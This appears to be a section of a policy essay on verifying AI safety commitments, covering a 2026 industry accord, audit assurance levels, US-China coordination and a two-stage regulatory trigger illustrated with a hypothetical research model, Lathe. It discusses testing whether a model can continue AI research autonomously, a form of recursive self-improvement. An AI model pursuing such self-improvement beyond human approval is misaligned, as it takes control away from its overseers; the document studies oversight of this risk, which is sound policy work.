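An agreement between companies depends on each one believing that the others are keeping to it. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and explains that "super intelligence" here means AI. The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These commitments could help a company catch its own mistakes, but competitors can't see whether the company is honouring them.

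Anthropic had already gone further by calling on AI developers to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. Amodei thinks the key to verifying any such promise is to give evaluators employee-like access. He adds that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

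Cheating is easier to detect under some rules than others. A company needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity to secretly train a model far above 10²⁶ operations, but it can break a 14-day wait just by giving a model a different job, which only its internal logs would show. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper recommends the second-lowest level for the leading developers in the near term, though a wary competitor may want more.

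Secrecy is another difficulty, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic showed, because competitors might not accept conclusions they cannot check. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to boards and in some cases regulators, and a summary to the public. Competitors would then have to trust the auditor, which is easier if every company uses auditors that meet the same standards and cannot choose a lenient one.

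The problem is harder between countries. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, so it would probably require an agreement between the two. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, but he also wants coordination with China. Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors read its companies' research logs, so a first agreement would probably have to rely on chips, data centres and electricity, even if laws within each country used more precise tests.

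### A cheap screen and a test of the route

Regulators can use easily observed measures without treating them as measures of danger. In a two-stage trigger, an easily measured input or score determines which models officials examine, and a test of the causal route then determines what the developer must do. The EU's system comes closest to this, since a model is first selected by a count of operations and then subject to an analysis of risk scenarios. California's law is similar, but the developer chooses the thresholds in its own framework.

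The screen's threshold should be low, because a dangerous model that it misses never gets the second test. A low threshold may also flag harmless models, whose developers must then pay for that test, so crossing it should not bring heavy duties.

As an invented example, suppose developers finish 200 large models a year, five of which can complete a dangerous route, and a full examination costs $2 million. A high compute threshold would require examining 30 models, including three of the dangerous ones, for $60 million. A lower threshold with extra conditions would require examining 60, including all five, for $120 million. Finding the other two dangerous models would therefore cost an extra $30 million each, which is little compared with the $1 billion in damage that California's law treats as catastrophic. The case for a low threshold weakens if examinations are slow or qualified examiners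 are scarce.

The screen also needs several alternative conditions, so that a model could qualify through its training operations, through a test score close to the best, or by doing a large share of a company's AI research. Lathe would qualify under the third condition even if its scores were ordinary. A company could avoid any one condition by changing how it trained or used a model, but it would be harder to avoid all three without giving up much of the model's value.

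In the second stage, examiners could start with inexpensive tests and run the limit eval only on models that pass them. For Lathe, examiners could copy the lab's research system to isolated computers and replace the monthly human instructions with an automatic "continue". If progress stopped, the lab might only have to keep logs and repeat the test after the next upgrade. If useful research continued, the waiting period could begin, and a person who understood the results would have to approve each change to the next model.

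This arrangement gives developers more certainty than a general ban on dangerous AI, because they can tell from published numbers whether they will face an examination and can read the test procedure in advance. They don't know what the result will be, just as a drug company doesn't when it starts a clinical trial. Officials would have to repeat the examination when the model or its tools changed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold, with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

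Some models would still get past the screen. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that merely complying with AI laws should not protect them. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability is not enough on its own. Liability would give Lathe's developer a reason to run the second test even if no law required it. However, courts award damages after the harm has happened, and a company could not pay for the largest catastrophes.
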